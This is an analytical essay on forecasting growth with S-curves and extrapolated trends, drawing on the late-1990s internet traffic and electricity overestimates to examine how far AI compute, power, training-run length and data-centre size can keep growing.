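dN/dt = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

Here N is the number of people who have adopted the product and M is the number who eventually will. The coefficient p is the rate at which the remaining people adopt independently of others, for example because they saw an advertisement. The coefficient q measures imitation, which grows stronger as more people adopt. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, about 3.6% of the eventual adopters buy in the first year, and sales peak after about six years, when 46% have adopted. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve with r = q and K = M.

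Both models suit products that people adopt once, such as a telephone line. Compute is harder to model, because total use is the number of users times requests per user times compute per request. The world's population limits the number of users, but the other two factors have no comparable limit.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Suppose two logistic curves both start at 1 and initially grow about 2.5x a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

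| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 28 | 38 | 39 |
| 6 | 71 | 196 | 244 |
| 8 | 94 | 604 | 1,526 |

After two years the curves differ by about 5%, much less than the 20–25% by which quarterly chip sales typically deviated from the fitted line in the second section. A forecaster also has to estimate r from the same data, and a slightly different estimate removes most of that 5%. If the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 starts out growing 2.44x a year instead of 2.5x, the two curves stay within about 1% of each other for the first two years. By year 8 that curve has reached 559, while the one with the lower ceiling has reached 94.

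A slowdown in growth takes a long time to detect when the data are noisy. On a logistic curve that starts at 2.5x a year, growth is still 2.3x when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling. At half the ceiling it is about 1.6x, a fall of 0.46 in the natural logarithm of the growth factor. With the quarterly noise of 0.15 assumed in the second section, noise alone gives the difference between two years' growth a standard deviation of 0.42. Comparing two single years might therefore not reveal the slowdown even at the halfway point.

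The Bass model has a similar problem. While N is small, yearly adoption is roughly pM + (q − p)N. A forecaster can therefore estimate pM from early sales, but not p and M separately. A market of 100 million people with p = 0.02 and a market of 200 million with p = 0.01 both start at 2 million adopters a year.

Published tests confirm that the ceiling is hard to estimate. In 1994 Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data and derived a rule of thumb. The estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. The test was favourable because real sales don't follow an exact logistic. In 1997 Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien fitted the Bass model to real and simulated data. They found that the estimated ceiling tended to be close to the number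 of adopters in the last period of data, and that it changed systematically as they added later periods. Forecasters who fit such a curve too early will therefore tend to expect saturation too soon.

The slowdown in AI chip sales is a small example. A single logistic curve fitted to growth of 6x in 2023 and 2.5x a year from 2024 would have levelled off at about 1.8 times mid-2024 sales. At 2.5x a year, sales passed that level in early 2025, and growth stayed near that rate well beyond it.

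A wrong ceiling matters less for forecasting when something will happen. If adoption initially grows 2.5x a year, raising the ceiling tenfold moves the halfway point only from year 5 to year 7.5. Two forecasters who disagree tenfold about the ceiling can therefore agree closely on next year's sales, and neither learns much about the ceiling if that sales forecast proves right.

### Stacked S-curves

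Growth can also continue past a ceiling when people find a new use for a product. In the next example, one use of compute follows the curve with a ceiling of 100. A second use starts at 1 in year 4 and follows the curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Original use | New use | Total | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 1 | 29 | – |
| 6 | 71 | 6 | 77 | 1.6x |
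| 8 | 94 | 38 | 132 | 1.3x |
| 10 | 99 | 196 | 295 | 1.5x |
| 12 | 100 | 604 | 704 | 1.5x |

In year 6 the new use makes up only 8% of the total, and overall growth is slowing just as it would before a lasting plateau. Before year 4 the new use does not appear in the data, so no fitting method could detect it.

This makes it almost impossible to test the popular claims that growth must flatten or that it will continue. After another year of fast growth, someone who expects flattening can say the ceiling is a little higher, and someone who expects continued growth can treat a slowdown as the gap before the next use. Either claim becomes testable only if the person making it names a use, a size and a date.

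AI revenue may have followed this pattern, with one surge after ChatGPT appeared and another when coding agents arrived. You and Bye suggest that the next surge could come from agents that can carry out large projects or from the automation of office work outside programming. They don't say when either would begin or how much revenue it would bring.

They also calculate how long the recent pace could last. Revenue growing 3x a year would rise 729-fold in six years, reaching $77 trillion if the starting point is OpenAI and Anthropic alone, or $128 trillion if it is the whole generative AI market. World output is a little over $100 trillion. You and Bye use this calculation to show that within about six years either growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy. They don't consider six more years of 3x growth a reasonable forecast.

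The calculation limits how long growth can stay at 3x a year, but it doesn't show when growth will slow. You and Bye say that growth in a maturing industry would usually be expected to fall from 3x a year to 2x, then to 1.5x, then to 1.2–1.3x. If the two companies' combined revenue followed that path, with 1.25x growth in each of the last three years, it would reach about $1.8 trillion after six years, roughly one fortieth of the extrapolated figure. You and Bye treat each further tripling as important evidence about AI's trajectory, but both paths begin with a year of 3x growth, so one more tripling would fit either path equally well.

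It would help to know how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from diffusion, meaning more people and firms adopting what already exists. Diffusion usually slows after a few years, while progress can create new demand for as long as it lasts. You and Bye judge that if yearly revenue exceeds $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving then. The two causes are hard to separate because developers replace their models every few months and few customers stay with an unchanged product.

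### The internet that doubled every 100 days

The best-documented mistake of this kind concerns internet traffic in the late 1990s. In 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6x a year. It credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of long-distance internet traffic.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated internet traffic in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999). Until the end of 1994 the US government funded the main long-distance network, or backbone, and published precise figures, but the private carriers that took over released very little. Coffman and Odlyzko therefore started from the number of users. About 20 million home accounts were online for 25 hours a month and received about 5,000 bits a second, or roughly 1,000 terabytes a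 month in total. Offices had more computers than homes, so total traffic had to be at least 2,000 terabytes a month. Public exchange points, where carriers pass traffic to each other, handled part of the total, about 1,200 terabytes a month, and that figure had been growing about 100% a year.

They found that traffic really had grown about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, when the web reached the general public. Before and after those two years, traffic roughly doubled each year. They traced the government's claim to an industry report whose data ended in 1996. The table compares the later estimates in Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001) with the traffic that doubling every 100 days from December 1996 would have produced.

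| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By 2000 the extrapolation was at least 1,000 times too high, an error far larger than the almost twofold uncertainty in the estimates.

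Anyone could have seen without private data that Internet traffic had not been doubling every three months since 1994. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* calculates that this rate would have increased traffic almost 17-million-fold in six years, enough to send 1.5 million bits a second to each of 500 million users around the clock. Most users had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet in 2000 the head of Level 3, a network company, cited the claimed growth rate to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

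Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* compares supply and demand on US long-distance networks between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Carriers increased the length of installed fibre 5x, and better equipment raised the capacity of each fibre about 100x. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500x, while demand grew about 4x.

Odlyzko blames two mistakes. Investors believed the false growth rate, and they applied it to the whole network, although the internet used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Voice calls used 45% and grew 10% a year, while private data lines used another 45% and grew 40% a year. With the internet doubling each year, total demand after four years would be

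0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.10^4 + 0.45 × 1.40^4 ≈ 4.0

times its starting level, which matches the growth that Odlyzko reports. If the internet's share had instead doubled every 100 days, demand would have grown about 2,500x, and even a 500-fold expansion would have been too small. The investors' conclusion followed from their growth rate, and the growth rate was wrong.

Traffic on two academic networks is evidence against the argument, made by some people in the industry, that new capacity would create its own demand. When the British network JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, traffic rose by less than a third, according to daily figures in Coffman and Odlyzko, although the network's operators described brisk use and suppressed demand. On the Swiss network SWITCH, traffic from the United States grew a steady 88% a year for almost five years, with only a brief spurt when the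 link's capacity tripled, according to Odlyzko. University users don't pay for each byte, so a fall in price might have had more effect on commercial customers. Still, if extra capacity caused a surge in traffic anywhere, it should have done so on a congested link that was free to use.

Much of the surplus stayed idle. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that only 10% of fibres carried traffic, and those used only 10% of their channels. In a later mailing-list discussion, *Dave Taht's question about all the redundant fiber that*, Odlyzko said his impression was that carriers never used much of the fibre from around 2000 because better fibre came on the market. Some of the empty conduits were useful for the newer fibre. Late demand may therefore not make an investment in fast-ageing equipment pay off, and AI chips age much faster than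 fibre.

Odlyzko's rule of annual doubling also failed eventually. Coffman and Odlyzko saw reasonable arguments that traffic would keep doubling every year until 2010. By 2008 Odlyzko put its growth at about 50% a year, according to The New York Times' *Video Road Hogs Stir Fear of Internet Traffic Jam* (2008). Careful measurement had corrected estimates of the current growth rate, but it couldn't show when that rate would change.

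An earlier forecast did better. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, to more than 150,000. At that rate it would have reached about 200 billion by 2000, as Coffman and Odlyzko point out. Forecasters around 1970 instead projected growth of 25–30% a year, and data transmission appears to have grown at close to 30% a year for most of the next three decades. So people can sometimes foresee that a burst of growth will end. But most of the forecasts in Coffman and Odlyzko's history failed, including repeated predictions that video telephones were about to become popular.

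### Coal for the internet

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that the internet would require many more power stations. Their article opens *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), a collection of the letters and emails that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that all computing used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. They also repeated the claim that web traffic doubled every three months.

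Their forecast erred more in its starting level than in its growth rate, which was fairly modest. They expected total electricity use to grow about 3% a year, so computing's consumption would have to grow about 18% a year to go from 13% to 50% of the total in ten years.

Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) checked the underlying estimate item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*. Mills had published that estimate separately. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

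| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Koomey and colleagues (TWh a year) | Main corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, not 250 kW |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | One server hosts several sites; 0.3 kW each, not 1.5 kW |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | A phone company's figure for electricity per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts for a typical PC and its accessories, not 1,000 |
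| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | Also 200 watts; seven hours of internet use a week, not 12 |

Together, the corrections cut Mills's total of 295 TWh by about a factor of eight. Some of the corrected values were rough guesses, such as five websites per server, but the errors in power per machine were too large for better guesses to justify the original figure. In his emails, Mills defended the estimate by citing a government survey that attributed about 4% of national electricity to computers in commercial buildings in 1995.

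The memo did not address future growth. In August 2000 Koomey published a longer rebuttal, which estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the power used to manufacture it, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's page *Energy End-Use Forecasting*. If computing had started at 3% and grown at the rate Huber and Mills implied, its share would have reached about 12% after a decade, not half. Koomey also reports, in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again*, that US electricity use grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000 than in the previous four years, although the economy grew faster.

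Two decades later, Eric Masanet and colleagues' *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) made the same argument on a global scale. It criticised simple extrapolations and put data centres at around 1% of world electricity use. Axios' *Study* (2020) gives the main result, that data centres' electricity use rose only 6% between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh, while their computing grew 550%. These figures mean that computing grew 26% a year and electricity per unit of computing fell 20% a year. Servers became more efficient, software let several workloads share one machine, and companies moved work from small server rooms to large sites that need less power for cooling.

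The level is less certain than the result suggests. *How much energy do data centers use?* compares estimates for 2020 ranging from 196 to 400 TWh. Masanet's team also warned industry and governments not to become complacent, according to the Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*. Some of the savings could happen only once, since a company that has moved its servers to an efficient site can't make the same move again.

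Data centre electricity use has since accelerated. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. In its 2024 report, the laboratory estimated that they had used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh, or 4.4% of US electricity, in 2023. Annual growth had risen from about 7% before 2018 to 18% afterwards, and the laboratory projected use of 325–580 TWh in 2028. By mid-2026 AI compute alone drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI. A steady draw of 23 GW uses about 205 TWh a year, as much as Masanet's estimate for all the world's data centres in 2018.

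Efficiency kept improving. The growth rates for AI supercomputers in the first section, 2.5x a year for performance and 2x for power, imply that power per unit of performance again fell 20% a year. The units differ from Masanet's, but the comparison suggests that computing began to grow faster. A 20% annual fall almost cancels 26% annual growth in computing, but if computing grows 2.5x a year, electricity use still doubles. Koomey and Masanet were right about the periods they studied, but treating their results as a permanent rule would have meant missing the acceleration.

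### Orders and grid requests

Forecasters who distrust fitted curves often turn to what customers have already requested. Orders and applications give some indication of future demand, but they overstate it during a shortage. For example, a buyer who needs 100 chips and expects the seller to deliver only half of each order might order 200. When the shortage ends, the buyer cancels the extra 100, so orders fall by half although the need for chips hasn't changed.

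Data-centre developers have a similar reason to file too many requests for grid connections. A connection can take years, so a developer who needs one site may apply in several places and build wherever power is available first. Other developers have no customer and hope to sell their place in the queue. These extra requests inflate the queue's growth as well as its size. If real demand doubles while the average number of applications per project rises from two to four, the queue grows fourfold.

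By the end of 2025, large customers in Texas had requested more than 200 GW, mostly for data centres. The record demand on the state's main grid was about 85 GW. A 2025 state law requires large customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas and to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. That fee won't deter many duplicate requests when the chips for one gigawatt cost about $34.5 billion, as in Anthropic's deal with Broadcom.

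Ohio provides better evidence because applicants there had to risk more money. In July 2025 state regulators approved terms that require new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests to AEP Ohio for power then fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. The drop shows that more than half of the requested capacity came from applicants who were unwilling to pay for most of it. Some of them may have had real projects that they moved to states with easier terms, so the drop doesn't measure speculation exactly.

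## What goes wrong when a trend is carried forward to very large systems?

Forecasters can rarely tell from sales data where growth will level off, but they know some limits in advance. A company can't own more compute than exists in the world, and a data centre can't use more electricity than its suppliers can generate. A trend measured while AI systems were small and far below these limits reveals little about them. Large projects also take longer to build, so growth can slow even when no limit is close.

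### Factors with a ceiling

Suppose a company owns 5% of the world's compute, its share grows 1.5x a year, and world compute grows 2.5x a year. The company's own compute then grows 3.75x a year (1.5 × 2.5). On a logarithmic graph this is a straight line, and nothing about the line shows that one of the two factors has to stop growing. The time left for that factor is

years left = ln(ceiling / present value) / ln(growth factor)

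If a company has 5% of the world's compute and its share grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the share reaches 100% after ln(20)/ln(1.5) = 7.4 years. A share can't exceed 100%, so after that the company's compute can grow no faster than the world total. Extrapolating the trend for ten years would give the company 288% of the world's compute.

The share will probably stop growing earlier, because competitors also buy chips. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI guessed that the leading company might get about 33% of the power capacity of American AI data centres. If 33% is the ceiling, the company in the example reaches it in only 4.7 years.

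The compute of a training run contains two factors of this kind, the share of the developer's compute that the run uses and the length of the run:

training compute = developer's compute × share used for the run × length of the run

In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute and that this dollar value was growing about 2.2x a year. With performance per dollar improving 49% a year, computing power would grow about 3.3x a year. If training runs also get 1.4x longer each year, training compute can grow 4.6x a year, close to the 5x trend for frontier language models. If runs stop getting longer, the share of compute used for the largest run has to grow about 1.5x a year to sustain the 5x trend. A developer that starts by using one third of its compute for that run would be using all of it in 2.6 years. Epoch AI thought developers could keep up 5x growth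 for another one or two years by giving training a larger share.

### The longest useful training run

Epoch AI estimates from data on 38 models that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B trained for 72 days. Epoch AI expects the growth to end because runs longer than about nine months stop being worthwhile.

The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose the release date is fixed, the run lasts T years, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that starts T years before the release has more time to calculate but uses technology that is T years old at the end:

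useful result = constant × T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by 3x a year and hardware performance per dollar by 1.35x a year. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

At the current pace, training runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval is wide partly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improve 2x a year, the best length is about 12 months, and at 6x a year it is less than six months.

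If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to 3.6x (5 divided by 1.4, the annual growth in run length). Over four years, compute would increase 163-fold instead of 625-fold. Epoch AI attributes about a third of scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Current rates imply about a fifth, measured in logarithms, so a third may overstate how much growth would be lost.

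Developers with a reason to keep training can also exceed this limit with little loss. In the formula, a 12-month run achieves 94% of the best possible result and uses 40% more compute than an 8.6-month run. Run lengths should therefore grow more slowly around 2027, but they may not stop at nine months. Developers could also keep training compute growing at the old rate by using more chips. The number of chips in the largest runs would then have to grow 1.4x a year faster than before, so any limits on the size of data centres would be reached sooner.

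### When one buyer becomes a large part of the market

As with chip components, a small buyer can grow faster than the supply for a while, but its share keeps rising:

share after t years = initial share × (buyer's growth factor / supply's growth factor)^t

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects what the leading machine of June 2030 would look like if past trends continue. The projection starts from xAI's Colossus 1, the leading machine of March 2025, and the numbers get large quickly.

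| | March 2025 | Growth a year | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6x | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9x | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 2.0x | 9 GW |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 2×10^20 | 2.5x | 2×10^22 |

The growth rates come from lines fitted to machines that were among the ten fastest when they started operating. The largest number of chips in a leading machine grew more slowly, from 27,648 in January 2019 to 200,000 in March 2025, or 1.4x a year. At that rate, the 2030 machine would have 1.1 million chips. So far the fitted rate has been closer to the actual count. Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had about 440,000 chips by June 2026, according to the company disclosures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The fitted rate implies about 360,000 by then, and the slower rate about 300,000.

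Two million chips would not be a large share of production in 2030, since TSMC already made one to two million H100s in 2024. The $200 billion cost would be about 0.2% of annual world output. But if the cost kept growing 1.9x a year, one machine would cost as much as annual world output by about 2040. On the faster trend of 2018, the cost of the $1 million run in the second section's example would pass world output in 2027. These comparisons give the latest date a trend could end, but it may end long before then.

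*Trends in AI Supercomputers* identifies power as the most likely obstacle. The 2030 machine would need 9 GW, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, while the largest existing industrial users, such as aluminium smelters, need around 1 GW. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the capacity of all American data centres to grow about 15% a year, from 40 GW to around 90 GW by 2030. Colossus 1 needed less than 1% of national data-centre capacity in early 2025, and the 2030 machine would need 10%. If the largest machine's power needs and national capacity both kept growing at their current rates, a single machine would need all of that capacity by 2034.

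Power has not yet slowed the growth of the largest sites. Epoch AI's database of data centres now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, not counting cooling, while the trend from Colossus 1 implies about 870 MW for November 2026. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend implies about 2,300 MW. The largest site is therefore ahead of the trend now and would be back on it in 2028 if no bigger project appears.

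The cost projection looks less secure. Colossus 1 cost about $23 billion per gigawatt, and the 2030 figures are based on nearly the same ratio. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 cost about $38 billion per gigawatt, and at that price 9 GW would cost $340 billion. The two costs per gigawatt may not cover the same items, since the Colossus 1 figure includes only hardware.

### Four limits on training runs in 2030

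In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. For each of four constraints, it estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest training run that supply would allow.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several American sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
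| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. This is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which exceeded GPT-2 by a similar factor. Power would be the first limit, followed by chip production. Epoch AI did not examine whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars the run would cost.

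The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4×10^25 FLOP and 16,000 H100 chips. With servers, networks and cooling, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power needed for it:

4 (more efficient chips) × 2 (8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic) × 3 (longer runs) = 24

Power demand would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to 6 GW. A factor of six in the 24-fold reduction in power comes from changes that developers can't keep repeating. They can switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic only once, and tripling the length of Llama's run takes it most of the way to the 8.6-month limit. Without these two changes, the run would need 34 GW. So a forecaster who extended the study's ratio of power to compute beyond 2030 would underestimate the power needed.

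Spreading a run over several sites gives it access to more power, but the estimate of how much is sensitive to its assumptions. Epoch AI expected American data centres to have 90 GW by 2030 and non-AI uses to need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. It assumed that the leading company would have 33% of this and use 80% of its share for one run, or about 8 GW. The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so a small change in either has a large effect on it. One run could use about 3 GW if total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, and about 15 GW if it grew 20%.

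Data centres have grown faster than this calculation assumed. It had AI capacity in North America growing 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which would bring it to about 9.5 GW by the end of 2026. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database already have 15.7 GW, and most of them are in the United States. The chip estimate doesn't look too high either. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5x a year, it will reach about 790 million by the end of 2029, and the study's central estimate of 100 million would be 13% of that.

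The range for data is wide because developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its training data. Compute then grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold uncertainty about tokens becomes a more than 2,000-fold uncertainty about FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of text and assumed that images, video and audio could triple the usable data. It left out most of the potential contribution from AI-generated data.

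Latency limits training speed in a way that adding chips can't fix. A model learns from its data in batches and has to finish one before starting the next. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. A very large model therefore has to process many batches in sequence, and each takes a minimum time to pass through all the model's layers. This limit is at least 15 times higher than the study's central result, so it matters little for 2030.

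A rough calculation suggests that the study's figure of 2×10^29 FLOP is still within reach. To get there by mid-2030 from Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute has to grow 3.3x a year, which is less than the 3.6x rate without longer runs. At its current estimated size of 1.475 million H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 could do about 2.3×10^28 FLOP in 8.6 months if it used 8-bit arithmetic and achieved 35% of its theoretical speed. That is nearly 50 times the compute of Grok 4 and about a ninth of the study's figure. But SpaceXAI shares the site among several users, and using all of its chips for a single run might not make business sense.

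### Do larger projects slow growth down?

The 2024 study also found that a developer could get much more power by paying for new power stations three to five years in advance, so the power available depends partly on how far ahead the developer plans. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times in general get longer as investments grow, and that this would soon slow the growth of compute.

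| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million–$1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Some of these figures are well supported. Google rents out chips at a few days' notice or less, and Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a cluster. ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and a fab then has to install them and raise its yields. The estimate for a new fab combines about three years of construction with an allowance for permits, which could take much less or much more time than allowed.

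Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. A straight line through the midpoints of the table, with renting placed at $30 million, gives almost exactly that slope. Without the last row, the new fab, the slope falls to about nine months.

Epoch AI applied the rule to OpenAI's $15 billion of compute. Growing 2.2x a year, it would reach $1 trillion after

ln(1,000/15) / ln(2.2) = 5.3 years

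Carrying the trend forward puts the trillion-dollar cluster around the start of 2031, close to Epoch AI's date of about 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it around 2035. The increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, or 1.8 tenfold steps. At one extra year per tenfold step, lead times at the end would be 1.8 years longer than in 2025. Adding this delay once moves the date only to late 2032.

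The remaining years come from accumulated delays. Epoch AI argues that investors won't commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once while the returns are uncertain, but will pay for one stage, wait until the system is running and earning money, and then decide about the next. Suppose each stage is delayed by the amount that lead times have risen since 2025. If investors scale up in two stages, multiplying their investment by 10 and then by 6.7, the delays are 1.0 and 1.8 years, or 2.8 in total. If they use four smaller stages, three of about 3.2x and one of 2.1x, the delays are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8 years, or 4.8 in total.

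| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |

Only the last cell reproduces the five-year delay. Epoch AI's example of cautious investment uses tenfold stages, which would put the trillion-dollar cluster in late 2033 by this calculation. Epoch AI also writes that lead times might plausibly increase by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although its main estimate is a year. With a four-month increase, even four stages would put the cluster in 2032.

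The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether investors wait. A longer lead time alone delays deliveries but doesn't slow their later growth. If a company orders 2.2x as many chips every year and each order takes three years instead of two, the chips arrive a year later, but their number still grows 2.2x a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that investors might wait less if better tests of AI systems let them predict returns before a system is in use.

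Events since the forecast suggest that AI companies often commit to spending before their revenue grows. Anthropic announced its $50 billion infrastructure plan before its revenue surged. Epoch AI derived its growth rate of 2.2x a year from OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. That spending was due to triple in 2026, so growth accelerated in the year after Epoch AI predicted a slowdown. One year of data from one company can't refute a forecast for 2035, but a trillion-dollar cluster by then would need average growth of only about 1.5x a year.

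Lead times have also been shorter than those in the table. Epoch AI itself mentions Colossus 1, which xAI completed in 122 days, although a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Its successor, Colossus 2, is a stronger counterexample because it is several times larger. Workers began clearing land for it in February 2025. The first 278,000 H100-equivalents were running by October, and by mid-June 2026 the site had 1.1 million, at a cost of $35.8 billion. That took less than 16 months, whereas the table gives two to three years for a slightly smaller investment. To get power quickly, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

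Meta is building more slowly. It began clearing land for its Hyperion site in Louisiana in December 2024, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* forecasts that the first phase will start operating in January 2028, about three years later. But in September 2025, Epoch AI's date for the site was still late 2029 or 2030.

These periods are somewhat shorter than full lead times because Epoch AI measures build times from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, which leaves out earlier planning and negotiations. At Colossus 2, the company could also use a building next door. Even so, two companies building at a similar scale differ by a factor of two, which is as large as the effect Epoch AI expects from an eightfold or tenfold increase in investment. Fabs are a better reason to expect a slowdown, because nobody has built one in as little as 16 months. The rule may therefore hold once AI chip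 production depends on new fabs, but be too pessimistic before then.

### The record for the largest site

Forecasters can test directly whether growth slows at large scale by comparing the trend in the size of the largest data centre with the sites under construction. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to ten successive records for size since August 2024. The records grew 3.3x a year, which is the seven-month doubling in the first section. Each site's capacity and starting date are uncertain, and when Epoch AI varied them at random in 1,000 simulations, 90% of the fitted rates were between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. Over four years, the lower rate gives growth of 28x and the higher rate 677x.

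Epoch AI then listed the sites that companies were already building. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site would be meaningfully larger until Google's Goodnight site reached 2.0 million in October 2027, about half of what the trend implied. Two larger sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion, would bring the largest site's capacity back towards the trend soon afterwards. Epoch AI therefore forecast that growth would pause for more than a year and then return to the trend.

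In August, Epoch AI expected a third building at Colossus 2 to raise the site to 1.8 million by February 2027. The forecast changed within two months, and Epoch AI's database now lists 1.475 million for the site.

| Date | Largest site, as projected in June 2026 | Trend | Largest site, by later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 1.4 million | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) |
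| February 2027 | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 1.9 million | 1.8 million (Colossus 2) |
| November 2027 | 3.5 million (Cedar Rapids) | 4.5 million | 2.3 million (Cedar Rapids) |
| January 2028 | 3.7 million (Hyperion) | 5.2 million | 4.1 million (Hyperion) |

So far the trend has been more accurate than the list of projects. The comparison is inexact because the first two trend values are calculated back from Epoch AI's line for January 2028, and the latest figure for Colossus 2 may partly reflect a new estimate of chips already there. As recently as 6 November, Epoch AI put the site's power at 946 MW. The increase to 1,246 MW is about half of what the third building should add, so part of that building may have started early.

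Projections for single sites have had mixed success. Abilene in Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, was projected to reach 1.0 million H100-equivalents on 1 November, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records 1.02 million on that day. Amazon's New Carlisle site reached its projected 820,000 in October, four months late. Meta's Prometheus was projected to reach 1.0 million by October but is now at 770,000. The dates in Epoch AI's log are weak evidence, since the log is generated automatically from a dataset and some entries may only record that a planned date has passed. For a Huawei site in Wuhu, it lists an increase to 97,000 on 1 November and a cut to 53,000 five days later.

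The list of projects missed the growth of 2026 because companies can expand a site faster than they can build a new one. Colossus 2 was on the June list, but its third building was not. Such a list is most reliable for dates too soon for a project not yet started to be finished. For later dates it tends to underestimate growth, like the analysts' flat budget forecasts.

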